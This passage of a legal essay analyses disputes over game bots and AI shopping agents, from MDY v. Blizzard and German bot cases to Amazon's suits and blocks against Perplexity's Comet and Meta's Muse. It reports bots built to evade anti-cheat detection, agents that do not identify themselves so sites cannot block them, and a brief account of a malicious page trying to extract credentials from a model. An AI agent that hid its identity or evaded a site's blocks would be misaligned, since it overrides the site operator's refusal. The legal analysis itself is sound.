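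Suppose that every term were a condition of a player's permission to copy the game, including a rule against naming characters after celebrities. A player who named her elf after a pop singer would immediately lose that permission. Because her computer copies the client into memory each time she plays, every later session would infringe Blizzard's copyright. The law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for infringement, while for breach of contract Blizzard could generally recover only its actual loss, which in this case would be close to nothing. A website that had encouraged her to use the name might also be liable. Callahan rejected the theory because it would let a software company turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

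Blizzard could not easily solve the problem by rewriting its terms. In the version at issue in a later German case, Blizzard declared that any use in breach of the licence restrictions, including the ban on bots, violated its copyright. Under Callahan's ruling, such a declaration is not enough, because the restriction itself must be connected to an exclusive right.

A defender of Blizzard's position could answer that the connection already exists, since the player is copying the client while the bot runs. Callahan's exception for payment partly supports this reply. She suggested that a licensee who keeps using a work without paying may infringe copyright, even though paying is no more an act of copying than playing by hand is. She treated payment as a special case because it is central to every commercial licence. The exception is sensible, but it shows that her test depends partly on a judgement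 about how much power copyright owners should have. That judgement seems right, because otherwise a player could infringe copyright by giving an elf a name that breaks the rules.

### Why selling Glider was still unlawful

Blizzard also brought a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 of the act bans trade in tools for circumventing, or getting around, technological measures that protect copyrighted works. One provision covers measures that control *access* to a work, such as a password. Another covers measures that protect a copyright owner's *rights*, such as software that prevents copying.

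Whether Warden controlled access depended on which part of the game a player wanted to reach. The trial judge had distinguished the program code, the more than 400,000 individual images and sounds, and the live experience of travelling through the world and meeting its inhabitants and other players. Warden did not control access to the first two, because anyone who had installed the client already had the code on their hard drive and could use other programs to view the images or play the sounds without connecting to Blizzard. Callahan compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front, an analogy she borrowed from a case about printer cartridges.

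The live world was different because players could reach it only through Blizzard's servers, and they had to pass Warden's checks to get in and stay in. Copyright protects the sights and sounds of a game being played separately from its code. MDY sold a product that it marketed as a way to get past Warden, so it violated the access provision with respect to the live world.

Warden usually failed to catch Glider, but that did not help MDY. The act applies to a measure that "effectively controls access", and Callahan read this as requiring only some degree of control. Otherwise the law would protect only barriers that nobody could get past, which have little need for legal protection. A platform developer may therefore be able to sue the seller of a bot even if the bot can evade the developer's checks.

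Blizzard lost under the provision on rights. It argued that Warden prevented unauthorized copying of the game into memory, but the ban on bots was only a promise, so Glider users still had permission to make those copies. Players could in theory infringe copyright by taking screenshots, but nobody had shown that Warden prevented this.

MDY's sales of Glider violated a copyright statute even though MDY had not infringed Blizzard's copyright by selling the bot, nor had users by running it. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had rejected this kind of result in 2004, in a case between two makers of garage door openers. One sold a universal remote that worked with the other's openers, which ran on copyrighted software. The Federal Circuit held that selling a circumvention tool is unlawful only if the tool has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. Otherwise, it feared, a person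 who disabled a burglar alarm in a house with copyrighted books inside would violate the act, and manufacturers could use trivial software to monopolise the market for accessories.

Callahan thought the wording of the act ruled out this limit. The provision on access mentions only a protected work, while the provision on rights mentions the rights of a copyright owner. The act also gives descrambling as an example of circumvention, although someone may descramble a film only to watch it. It also lets the Library of Congress exempt certain noninfringing uses from the ban on circumventing access controls, and that power would have little purpose if the ban did not cover those uses. She wrote that the policy concerns were mainly for Congress to address.

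Callahan's reading of the text is persuasive, but it gives developers broad power. A company with copyrighted material behind an automated check may be able to sue the maker of any tool the check is meant to keep out, even a harmless one. Callahan left some room to limit this power, noting that Blizzard was not trying to drive a rival game out of business. She did not decide what should happen if a company used section 1201 to violate antitrust law, or whether fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, could be a defence. MDY also argued, too late, that Glider fell under an exemption for independently created programs. According to Justia's *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc., et al*, the court amended its opinion in February 2011 to say that it would not consider this argument.

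Without Warden, Blizzard would have had no circumvention claim, because its conduct code alone would have given Glider nothing to circumvent. Donnelly's first version of Glider had no features for avoiding detection. He added them only after Warden started banning his customers.

### Interference with contract

Blizzard's remaining claim came closest to enforcing the conduct code against an outsider. Under Arizona law, someone who wrongfully causes another person to break a contract may have to pay for the damage. Blizzard had to show that it had a valid contract with its players, that MDY knew about it and intentionally caused players to break it, that MDY acted improperly, and that Blizzard suffered damage.

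Callahan found that Blizzard had satisfied every requirement except impropriety. MDY's website had told customers that using Glider violated the terms. Arizona courts judge impropriety by weighing seven factors, chiefly the nature of the conduct and the motive behind it. Blizzard presented evidence that MDY had helped players break the rules and hide it, making a profit of between $3.5 million and $4 million. It also argued that Glider flooded the game's economy with goods and strained the servers, because bots stay online longer than people do. MDY replied that the terms had not clearly banned bots when Donnelly created Glider. It presented evidence that Glider helped people with limited motor skills or long working hours to play, and that it had improved some users' romantic relationships by reducing their time on the game.

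The trial judge had decided this claim for Blizzard without a trial, but Callahan ruled that he should not have done so because the evidence on impropriety conflicted. She rejected MDY's argument that federal copyright law overrode the claim, since Blizzard was enforcing promises rather than copyright. She upheld the order forbidding MDY to violate the access provision again but set aside the rest of the judgment, including Donnelly's personal liability. The Ninth Circuit's mandate in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2011) returned the case to the trial court on February 28.

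The dispute over impropriety shows why the wording of a conduct code matters even for people who never agreed to it. A bot seller can more plausibly claim to have acted in good faith if the rule mentions only "cheats". (Whether the toolmaker or the user is responsible under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a separate issue, which arises in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent.)

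### Bossland and the German law of unfair competition

Blizzard also sued Bossland, a German company that had been selling bots for World of Warcraft since 2009. Its bots included Honorbuddy, which found and completed quests, and Gatherbuddy, which collected raw materials such as herbs and ores. Neither responded when other players spoke to it. Both contained a component called TripWire, which ended the user's game when Warden was about to detect the bot.

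In *World of Warcraft II* (2017), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled for Blizzard under an unfair competition rule against deliberately obstructing a competitor. Callahan had observed that Blizzard and MDY did not compete in the market for online role-playing games. The German court used a broader test and found that Blizzard and the defendant were competitors because both offered software for the same game and sales of one product could harm sales of the other.

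Blizzard could use this law only if its ban on bots was legally binding on players. Because Bossland challenged the ban, the court reviewed it as a standard contract term, a review that serves some of the same purposes as the American doctrine of unconscionability in Bragg's case. A sports association's rules are exempt from this review because the athletes and the association share an interest in orderly competition, but Blizzard's rules were not exempt because they also determined what paying customers could use and when they could lose their accounts. The ban passed the review because players had expressly accepted it when they created their accounts, and the phrase "automation software (bots)" was clear even to someone who did not know the English word "bots".

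The Bundesgerichtshof explained that disregarding a valid contract term is not usually enough to constitute unfair competition, because contractual duties would then bind everyone, as property rights do. Callahan had a similar concern about treating every licence breach as copyright infringement. The German court required special circumstances and found two. Bossland's bots changed the game Blizzard was selling, which depended on equal chances for all players, and they evaded Warden. Circumvention mattered in both countries, but in Germany it was part of the evidence of unfairness rather than a separate violation.

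Bossland objected that Blizzard had not shown any actual loss after years of bot sales. The court replied that conduct only has to be capable of obstructing a competitor, although a purely theoretical possibility is not enough. It relied on general experience and on forum posts and complaints in which annoyed players considered leaving. Bossland also argued that bots might attract people who lacked the patience for the early levels. The court refused to count such benefits in Bossland's favour and held that the organiser of a game is generally free to decide which aids to allow. Blizzard obtained an order against offering the bots in Germany. It also won on its trade marks, which Bossland had infringed by advertising a "World of Warcraft Bot", although the court sent part of the damages claim back for reconsideration.

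Blizzard had already won a copyright case against Bossland in October 2016. Beckendorf (2017) reports in *Supreme Court rules on bot software* that the Bundesgerichtshof found that using the bot software commercially infringed the game developer's copyright. Blizzard's terms allowed players to use the service only for their own non-commercial entertainment. Because the ruling concerned commercial use, it does not establish that an ordinary player infringes copyright by using a bot.

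### Sony v. Datel

Sony relied on copyright in its case against Datel and lost. Datel sold Action Replay and other products for the PlayStation Portable, a handheld console. According to SKW Schwarz's *Action Replay II* (2025), Datel's software let players get around restrictions such as time limits. It ran alongside the game and changed variables, the values that a game stores in memory and uses while running. For example, if a game stores the number of seconds left in a race, the cheat software can keep resetting that number. The game's own code is unchanged, but it behaves as though time had not run out.

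The Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this infringes the special copyright protection that a European directive gives to computer programs. In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Datel Design and Development Ltd* (2024) that it does not. The protection covers a program's source code, which programmers write, and its object code, which the machine runs, because someone could use either to reproduce the program. Slaughter and May's *Sony v Datel* explains that nobody could re-create the game from the variables that Datel's software changed. The Bundesgerichtshof applied this ruling on July 31, 2025. According to heise online's *BGH rules against Sony*, the German court reasoned that the cheats changed how the program ran but not the program itself.

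European and American law lead to much the same result on this point. Glider is an even clearer case than Datel's software, since it only pressed keys and moved the mouse. A tool that changes code, however, may still infringe. TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* contrasts Sony's case with one about a web ad blocker. The Bundesgerichtshof told a lower court in that case to determine whether the blocker altered bytecode, an intermediate form of program code that a browser processes, and whether copyright protected that code.

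Sony's defeat did not overturn Blizzard's 2017 victory over Bossland, because the European ruling interpreted the directive on computer programs, not German unfair competition law. Developers in Germany can therefore still try to stop bot sales under that law. Their case will be easier to make for a game like World of Warcraft, where a bot gives its owner an advantage over paying customers, than for a game that people play alone.

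## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose web browser can shop for its users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking law. Blizzard had instead used copyright law against the seller of the game bot Glider. Amazon did not need a contract with Perplexity, but it had to show that Perplexity itself, and not only the people using its browser, had accessed Amazon's computers. A trial judge thought Amazon would probably succeed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which had also decided the Glider case, disagreed. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent of this kind, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

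### Comet and the missing label

Perplexity released its Comet browser in the summer of 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and displays web pages much as Google Chrome does. It also has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can search a shop and buy something when the user asks. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the appeals court's opinion reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*.

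SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the store, and repeated this once the Assistant began shopping there. Thubron's *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent* reports that Amazon's Conditions of Use, its conduct code for customers, forbid using account information for the benefit of a third party and ban tools that gather and extract data. It is debatable whether either rule covers Comet. A shopper who sends the Assistant to buy a toaster is using her account mainly for her own benefit, and a screenshot of a product page may or may not count as extracting data.

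The companies' main disagreement was about whether Perplexity should identify its Assistant to Amazon. A browser sends every website a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the browser and its version. Amazon wanted Perplexity to disclose in this string when the Assistant was active, and Perplexity chose not to. Amazon acknowledged that the disclosure would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a strong reason to leave it out. The operator of a Second Life bot has the same reason not to declare the bot when estates refuse declared bots.

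Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025). "Disguising" may be too strong a word, because Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers that use it, such as Brave, also send Chrome's user-agent string. Amazon had a stronger argument about Perplexity's repeated refusals to say when software was doing the shopping.

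Amazon tried to block Comet by technical means, but the blocks failed. In October 2025 it sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation", arguing that users had given Comet access to their own accounts, so the agent had the same permissions they did. It also accused Amazon of preferring human shoppers because advertisements and product placements can sway them. Amazon does have money at stake, with advertising revenue of roughly $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

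Amazon answered that other intermediaries identify themselves, as delivery apps do to restaurants and online travel agencies do to airlines. This comparison better supports requiring agents to identify themselves than allowing Amazon to refuse them. A travel agency usually deals with the airline as a separate business, whereas the Assistant shops through an account that Amazon has already given the customer.

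Amazon also argued that Comet made shopping worse and put customers' data at risk. Comet users have also raised concerns about their data in a separate class action, described in Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. They allege that the browser sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even if they have turned off access to their browsing history and never opened the Assistant.

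Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

### The user's permission and the website's

To win a CFAA claim of this type, a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information from it. The computer must be "protected," which includes practically any computer connected to the internet. The company must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Two earlier cases dealt with the meaning of "authorization" and "access."

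The first was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but the company switched to other addresses and kept accessing the accounts. The court held that the users' permission was enough until the letter arrived.

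The judges compared this to a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend lends him the key, but the bank throws him out and bans him because he arrives carrying a shotgun. The key does not entitle him to return, because he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A platform developer therefore could not sue under the CFAA over a breach of its conduct code alone, but it could sue an outsider who continued after a personal warning.

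The Supreme Court decided the second case, *Van Buren v. United States*, in 2021. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled that he had not violated the CFAA, because the statute depends on whether a person can access a part of the computer (whether the "gates" are "up or down"), not on his reasons for doing so. Otherwise, an employee who broke her employer's rules by reading the news on an office computer might be a criminal. The court also described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or a database.

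*Power Ventures* was the more useful case for Amazon because Amazon, like Facebook in that case, had sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the software. Perplexity could use the definition of "access" in *Van Buren* to argue that it had never entered Amazon's computers.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Perplexity while the case was pending. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted it on March 9, 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Following *Power Ventures*, she concluded that Amazon's letter had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its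 users.

The order barred Perplexity from using Comet, or any other AI agent, in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also barred Perplexity from creating or using accounts for this purpose and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. The order covered software that acts "autonomously or semi-autonomously" for a user, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

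Perplexity had asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market valuation, to compensate it if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Chesney required no bond because she lacked the information to estimate the losses from keeping Comet out of only Amazon accounts. She also refused to suspend the order during the appeal, but gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. The Ninth Circuit suspended it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the ban never took effect.

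Chesney had thought the question was close, but she wrote a short order with little detail about how the Assistant worked. McCarthy (2026), a lawyer who follows data-access cases, recalled in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that he had called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. His harshness is understandable, because Chesney decided whether Amazon's permission was necessary but largely assumed that Perplexity was the one that needed it.

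### The arguments on appeal

On appeal, Perplexity focused on that assumption, arguing that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's systems. It said that Amazon sent pages to the user's browser, the Assistant examined them there, and the screenshots then went to Perplexity separately. Perplexity compared the Assistant to autofill, which enters a user's address or card number in an online form without the browser's maker visiting the shop. It also argued that any intention to enter a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase.

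Amazon replied that autofill does not determine where to navigate next. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving through the store, so Amazon considered the Assistant's actions to be Perplexity's. In its brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation", according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

This reply answers the autofill comparison well. A shopper using autofill knows what the software will type and where, but one who asks for a cheap toaster has left most of the decisions to a model on Perplexity's servers. However, the reply shows only that Perplexity influenced what happened inside the store, and Amazon still had to show that such influence counts as entry.

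Several organisations filed briefs as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court their views. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported Perplexity. They urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the two statutes, as the institute explained in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

A broad reading could also affect software unrelated to shopping that runs in a person's browser against a platform's wishes. In 2020, for example, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers whose browser extension copied the political ads volunteers saw. If the maker of such software counts as accessing every site where people use it, a letter from the platform could expose the researchers to an anti-hacking claim.

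The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long wanted to limit the CFAA to computer break-ins, also asked the court to reverse the injunction. The co-signers of its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) included EleutherAI, an AI research group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has an obvious interest in not being held liable for its users' visits to websites. Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines, whose members run many of the websites that agents would visit, also filed briefs.

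At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a decades-old law. Perplexity's lawyer, Chris Michel, argued that Amazon was stretching a criminal statute merely because it wanted customers to use its website the way it preferred, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*.

### Why the user accessed Amazon

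The Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, reviewed Chesney's decision for abuse of discretion. That standard normally gives a trial judge considerable latitude, but misapplying the law to the facts is still an abuse of discretion, and Smith concluded that Chesney had done so on the question of "access".

Smith first considered whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Only the browser did. After the browser displayed a page, the Assistant sent the user's request and information about the page to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for what to do on the page.

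Amazon could still succeed if Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers through the Assistant. Smith turned to the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. He cited a dictionary and a definition in the federal criminal code's chapter on firearms, under which "whoever" includes individuals, companies and partnerships; software is not listed. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was still "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

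This rules out the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but it could still be either the user or Perplexity, since the list includes companies. Smith concluded that it was the user. Under the *Van Buren* definition, access means gaining entry, and he held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions do not, "by themselves", amount to entry.

However, the route of the messages cannot settle every such case. A criminal who takes over thousands of home computers and orders them to break into a bank is plainly a hacker, even though his own machine never contacts the bank. The computers' owners did not ask for the visit and have no right to be inside the bank's system, whereas a Comet user has asked the Assistant to visit Amazon and has an Amazon account. Smith's conclusion is most convincing if it rests on these differences as well as on the lack of a connection between Perplexity's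 servers and Amazon's.

Facebook had blocked Power Ventures' own internet address, so there was little doubt that the company had entered Facebook's computers, and most of the analysis in *Power Ventures* concerned authorization. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial-court decision about a browser extension that collected only data Meta had already sent to its users. The judge in that case held that the extension was not proactively accessing Meta's servers, but Smith thought the Assistant did more than collect data passively. Neither precedent fitted well, and he acknowledged that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for an agent.

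Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words of the CFAA define both the crime and the civil wrong. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its users might be guilty of helping it. He doubted that Congress had meant to make people criminals for shopping through an AI browser, or to extend a law against hacking this far.

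The concern for users is somewhat awkward, because the ruling makes them the only people who access Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his own comments to McCarthy's post, asked where this leaves them if Amazon decides to pursue them instead. A customer who breaks the Conditions of Use is probably safe from the CFAA for that alone, because *Power Ventures* requires more than a breach of terms. She would be less safe if Amazon had warned her personally and she carried on. (In September 2026 Amazon began showing such a notice to people who used Muse, a shopping agent from Meta.)

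The California claim failed for the same reason. The state's statute is broader because it covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed" without permission, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. It could fairly easily cover a company that tells the Assistant which button to press. Smith replied that the statute still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. His reasoning is weaker here than on the federal claim, since the user and the company could both have caused the access.

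### Harm, fairness and the public interest

A company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case and that it faces irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. The court must also weigh whether an order would be fair to both sides and serve the public interest.

Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon claimed the Assistant degraded the shopping experience, but he considered this harm more abstract than the loss of goodwill a shop suffers when customers receive the wrong product. He also expected customers who disliked the experience to blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon had presented only limited evidence of a security risk.

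Because Amazon was unlikely to win, the balance of fairness favoured Perplexity. Smith wrote that an injunction against probably lawful conduct "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Two ways to order a toaster

Suppose Ruth, who is signed in to Amazon on her laptop, asks the Comet Assistant to buy a toaster for under $40. Her browser requests a page of search results from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity, where a model picks a $34 toaster and returns an instruction to click on it. Her browser then requests the product page from Amazon. The Assistant and the browser repeat these steps for the basket, the delivery address and the payment.

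If the purchase takes eight clicks, Perplexity sends eight instructions, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from Ruth's laptop. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ruth used a tool to access Amazon.

Now suppose she uses another agent, whose browser runs in the provider's data centre. She types the same request on her phone. The provider's computer opens Amazon, signs in to her account with login details she has supplied, and buys the toaster. Her phone shows only a delivery message, and Amazon receives every request from the provider's computer.

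The first step of Smith's reasoning no longer works in this case, because the provider's computer does communicate directly with Amazon's. The provider now resembles Power Ventures, which had also entered other people's accounts with their permission. A warning letter from Amazon might therefore end the provider's authorization. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use.

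The provider could still argue that Ruth is the one who accesses Amazon, using a browser she rents. A copyright case that Goldman teaches might support this by analogy. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record television programmes on machines it operated, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But Ruth did not choose the toaster or any of the clicks, whereas Cablevision's customers chose the exact programme they recorded.

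Goldman also recalled *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that bought scarce concert tickets. As he understood the facts, ticket brokers ran the software, but its maker, RMG, relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. An agent provider that leaves the browser on Ruth's laptop but relays the browser's requests to avoid Amazon's blocks would be in a similar position.

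The two toaster orders differ little for Ruth or for Amazon. In both, a model ignores the same advertisements and charges the same card. A rule based on where the browser runs therefore lets a provider reduce its legal risk while still doing most of what Amazon objects to. But the distinction matters for security. A provider that signs in from its own data centre may have to keep working login details for thousands of customers, and a single break-in could expose them all. If logins stay on customers' own computers, a thief has to attack each customer separately.

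ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit left open whether a provider that exercised more control over its agent could also be accessing the site. Suppose Ruth once told an agent on her laptop to replace any kitchen appliance that breaks. Six months later, a smart plug reports that the toaster has failed, and the agent orders another from Amazon while she is asleep. The browser is still hers, but she did not ask for this particular visit. It is harder to say that she *intentionally* accessed Amazon that night, though her standing instruction might be enough.

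### What the ruling left open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He limited the holding to the meaning of "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's use of Amazon as described in the evidence. Since Amazon was likely to fail on access, he did not need to decide whether it had validly withdrawn its authorization or suffered $5,000 in losses. The ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction and did not end the lawsuit.

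Smith expressly left open tort claims. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, here the servers, and tortious interference, which resembles Blizzard's claim that the seller of Glider caused players to break their contracts. It also mentions the ban on circumventing access controls, under which Blizzard won. For that claim, Amazon would have to show that its blocks controlled access to copyrighted material and that Perplexity circumvented them. None of these claims requires Perplexity to have accepted Amazon's terms.

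In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users. It can forbid customers to shop through agents and close the accounts of those who do. This lets Amazon penalise Ruth but not Perplexity, and Amazon would lose sales by closing the accounts of people who were trying to buy something. It also has to detect the agent first. If the user-agent string doesn't identify the agent, Amazon must infer its presence from behaviour, and it could lose a customer who merely clicks quickly if it infers wrongly.

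Goldman saw problems whether or not courts readily enforce such terms. If they do, people may have to check whether they have permission before visiting an ordinary website, and could incur liability by accident. If they do not, a company that has clearly told an agent provider to stay away may have little legal support. Websites need some power to exclude visitors so they can defend themselves against attacks, but he expected them to claim more power than they need.

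### The amended complaint

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that the petition called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, and the case continued in San Francisco.

Amazon filed an amended complaint there on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could be serious because the ruling depended heavily on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they did, it could argue that the panel had based its decision on incorrect facts.

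Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint. At this stage a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, without weighing the evidence. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Such a claim would fit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. If the user is a Perplexity employee who signs in to Amazon to test or adjust the Assistant, the company can hardly argue that someone else accessed the site.

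The judge then dismissed part of the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The public summary of the ruling gives no reason for treating Apple's mobile devices differently.

One possible reason is that the Assistant works differently on them. Apple has generally required browsers on its mobile devices to use its own browser engine, the software that loads and displays web pages, so Perplexity could not transfer the desktop version of Comet unchanged. If Perplexity's servers do more of the work on an iPhone, and those servers contact Amazon, the purchase would resemble Ruth's second toaster order. This would also fit Amazon's accusation about the servers, but it is conjecture.

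Perplexity brought Comet to phones after the desktop release, and the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the evidence gathered for a motion that Amazon filed in November 2025. The judge may therefore have treated the mobile version as a question that the Ninth Circuit had not decided. Amazon still has to prove how the Assistant works on an iPhone and who accesses Amazon's servers in that version.

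## Amazon's block on Meta's shopping agent Muse

After the Ninth Circuit ruled that shoppers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, Amazon turned to its contract with shoppers, the Conditions of Use. On the evening of September 20, 2026, it began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched in the United States twelve days earlier. Anyone who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

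Muse also handles email, calendars and restaurant bookings. If a service has a public API, an interface for other software, Muse connects through it, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Otherwise it opens the service's website in a browser, as it did with Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* explains that Muse asks the user to confirm a purchase and can pay with a single-use card.

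### Amazon's objections and Meta's design

Search Engine Journal (2026) examined Amazon's three reasons for the block. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials", such as passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Constantin reports that Meta declined.

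Meta had largely conceded the point about identification on launch day, when it wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". It disputes the point about passwords. Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in a data centre, where a program called authd stores the user's passwords. The language model receives only placeholders. When Muse signs in to a shop, a component called Sentinel swaps the placeholder for the real password as the request leaves the machine. A malicious web page that tricked the model into revealing everything it had received would therefore get placeholders instead of passwords.

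Both companies could be right, since Muse can store a password that its model never sees. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design and no evidence from Amazon that the storage was unsafe. An outside audit could settle whether it is safe. But the placeholders don't address Amazon's related complaint that Muse can open a customer's account pages and order history. An agent has to read a page to use it, so this information reaches the model. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* mentions that Meta is working on a "Confidential VM" with stronger protection for such data.

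All three objections concern Meta, but the Conditions of Use bind the shopper. According to SC Media, they require an agent to include identifying text in its requests. Meta controls what Muse sends, so a shopper cannot add that text and can comply only by not using Muse on Amazon. Amazon might have a stronger anti-hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity, because Muse's browser runs in a data centre rather than on the shopper's own device. Amazon declined to say whether it would sue.

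### How a website recognises an agent

The simplest way for a provider to identify its agent is to put the agent's name in the user-agent string, where Amazon had wanted Perplexity to disclose its Assistant. Many crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, identify themselves this way, but the label is voluntary and easy to fake.

The robots.txt file relies on these labels. Website owners have used this public file since 1994 to list requests to automated visitors. Each entry gives a label and the pages that software with that label should not visit, and the line "Disallow: /" covers the whole site. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI crawlers to its file, including some from Meta, Google and Huawei, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That November it added the agent that ChatGPT uses to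 fetch live pages. When Search Engine Journal read the file on September 22, 2026, Amazon was asking 99 agents to stay off the whole site.

The file cannot force any of them to comply. The agent has to fetch it, find the entry that applies and follow that entry, but the server sends pages to whoever requests them, whether or not they comply. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* also notes that the file is not legally binding.

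Another problem is that Muse has no label of its own. Meta's documentation lists five crawlers, three of which Amazon refuses by name, but Muse is not among the five. Like Comet, Muse uses Chrome's open-source code and appears to be an ordinary customer, so Amazon has no name to put in the file. Amazon could set its servers to reject the browser's label, but that would also turn away people who use the same browser.

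Amazon uses a general entry in its robots.txt file to ask crawlers the file does not name to stay out of the cart, sign-in and account pages. If Muse obeyed that entry, it could look at products but not buy them, so Search Engine Journal's conclusion that the file cannot refuse Muse is slightly too strong. Meta could reply that the file is meant for crawlers that roam the web by themselves, not for a browser sent by a customer. Amazon could extend the general entry to the whole site, but that would also refuse the crawler that creates previews of Amazon links on Facebook.

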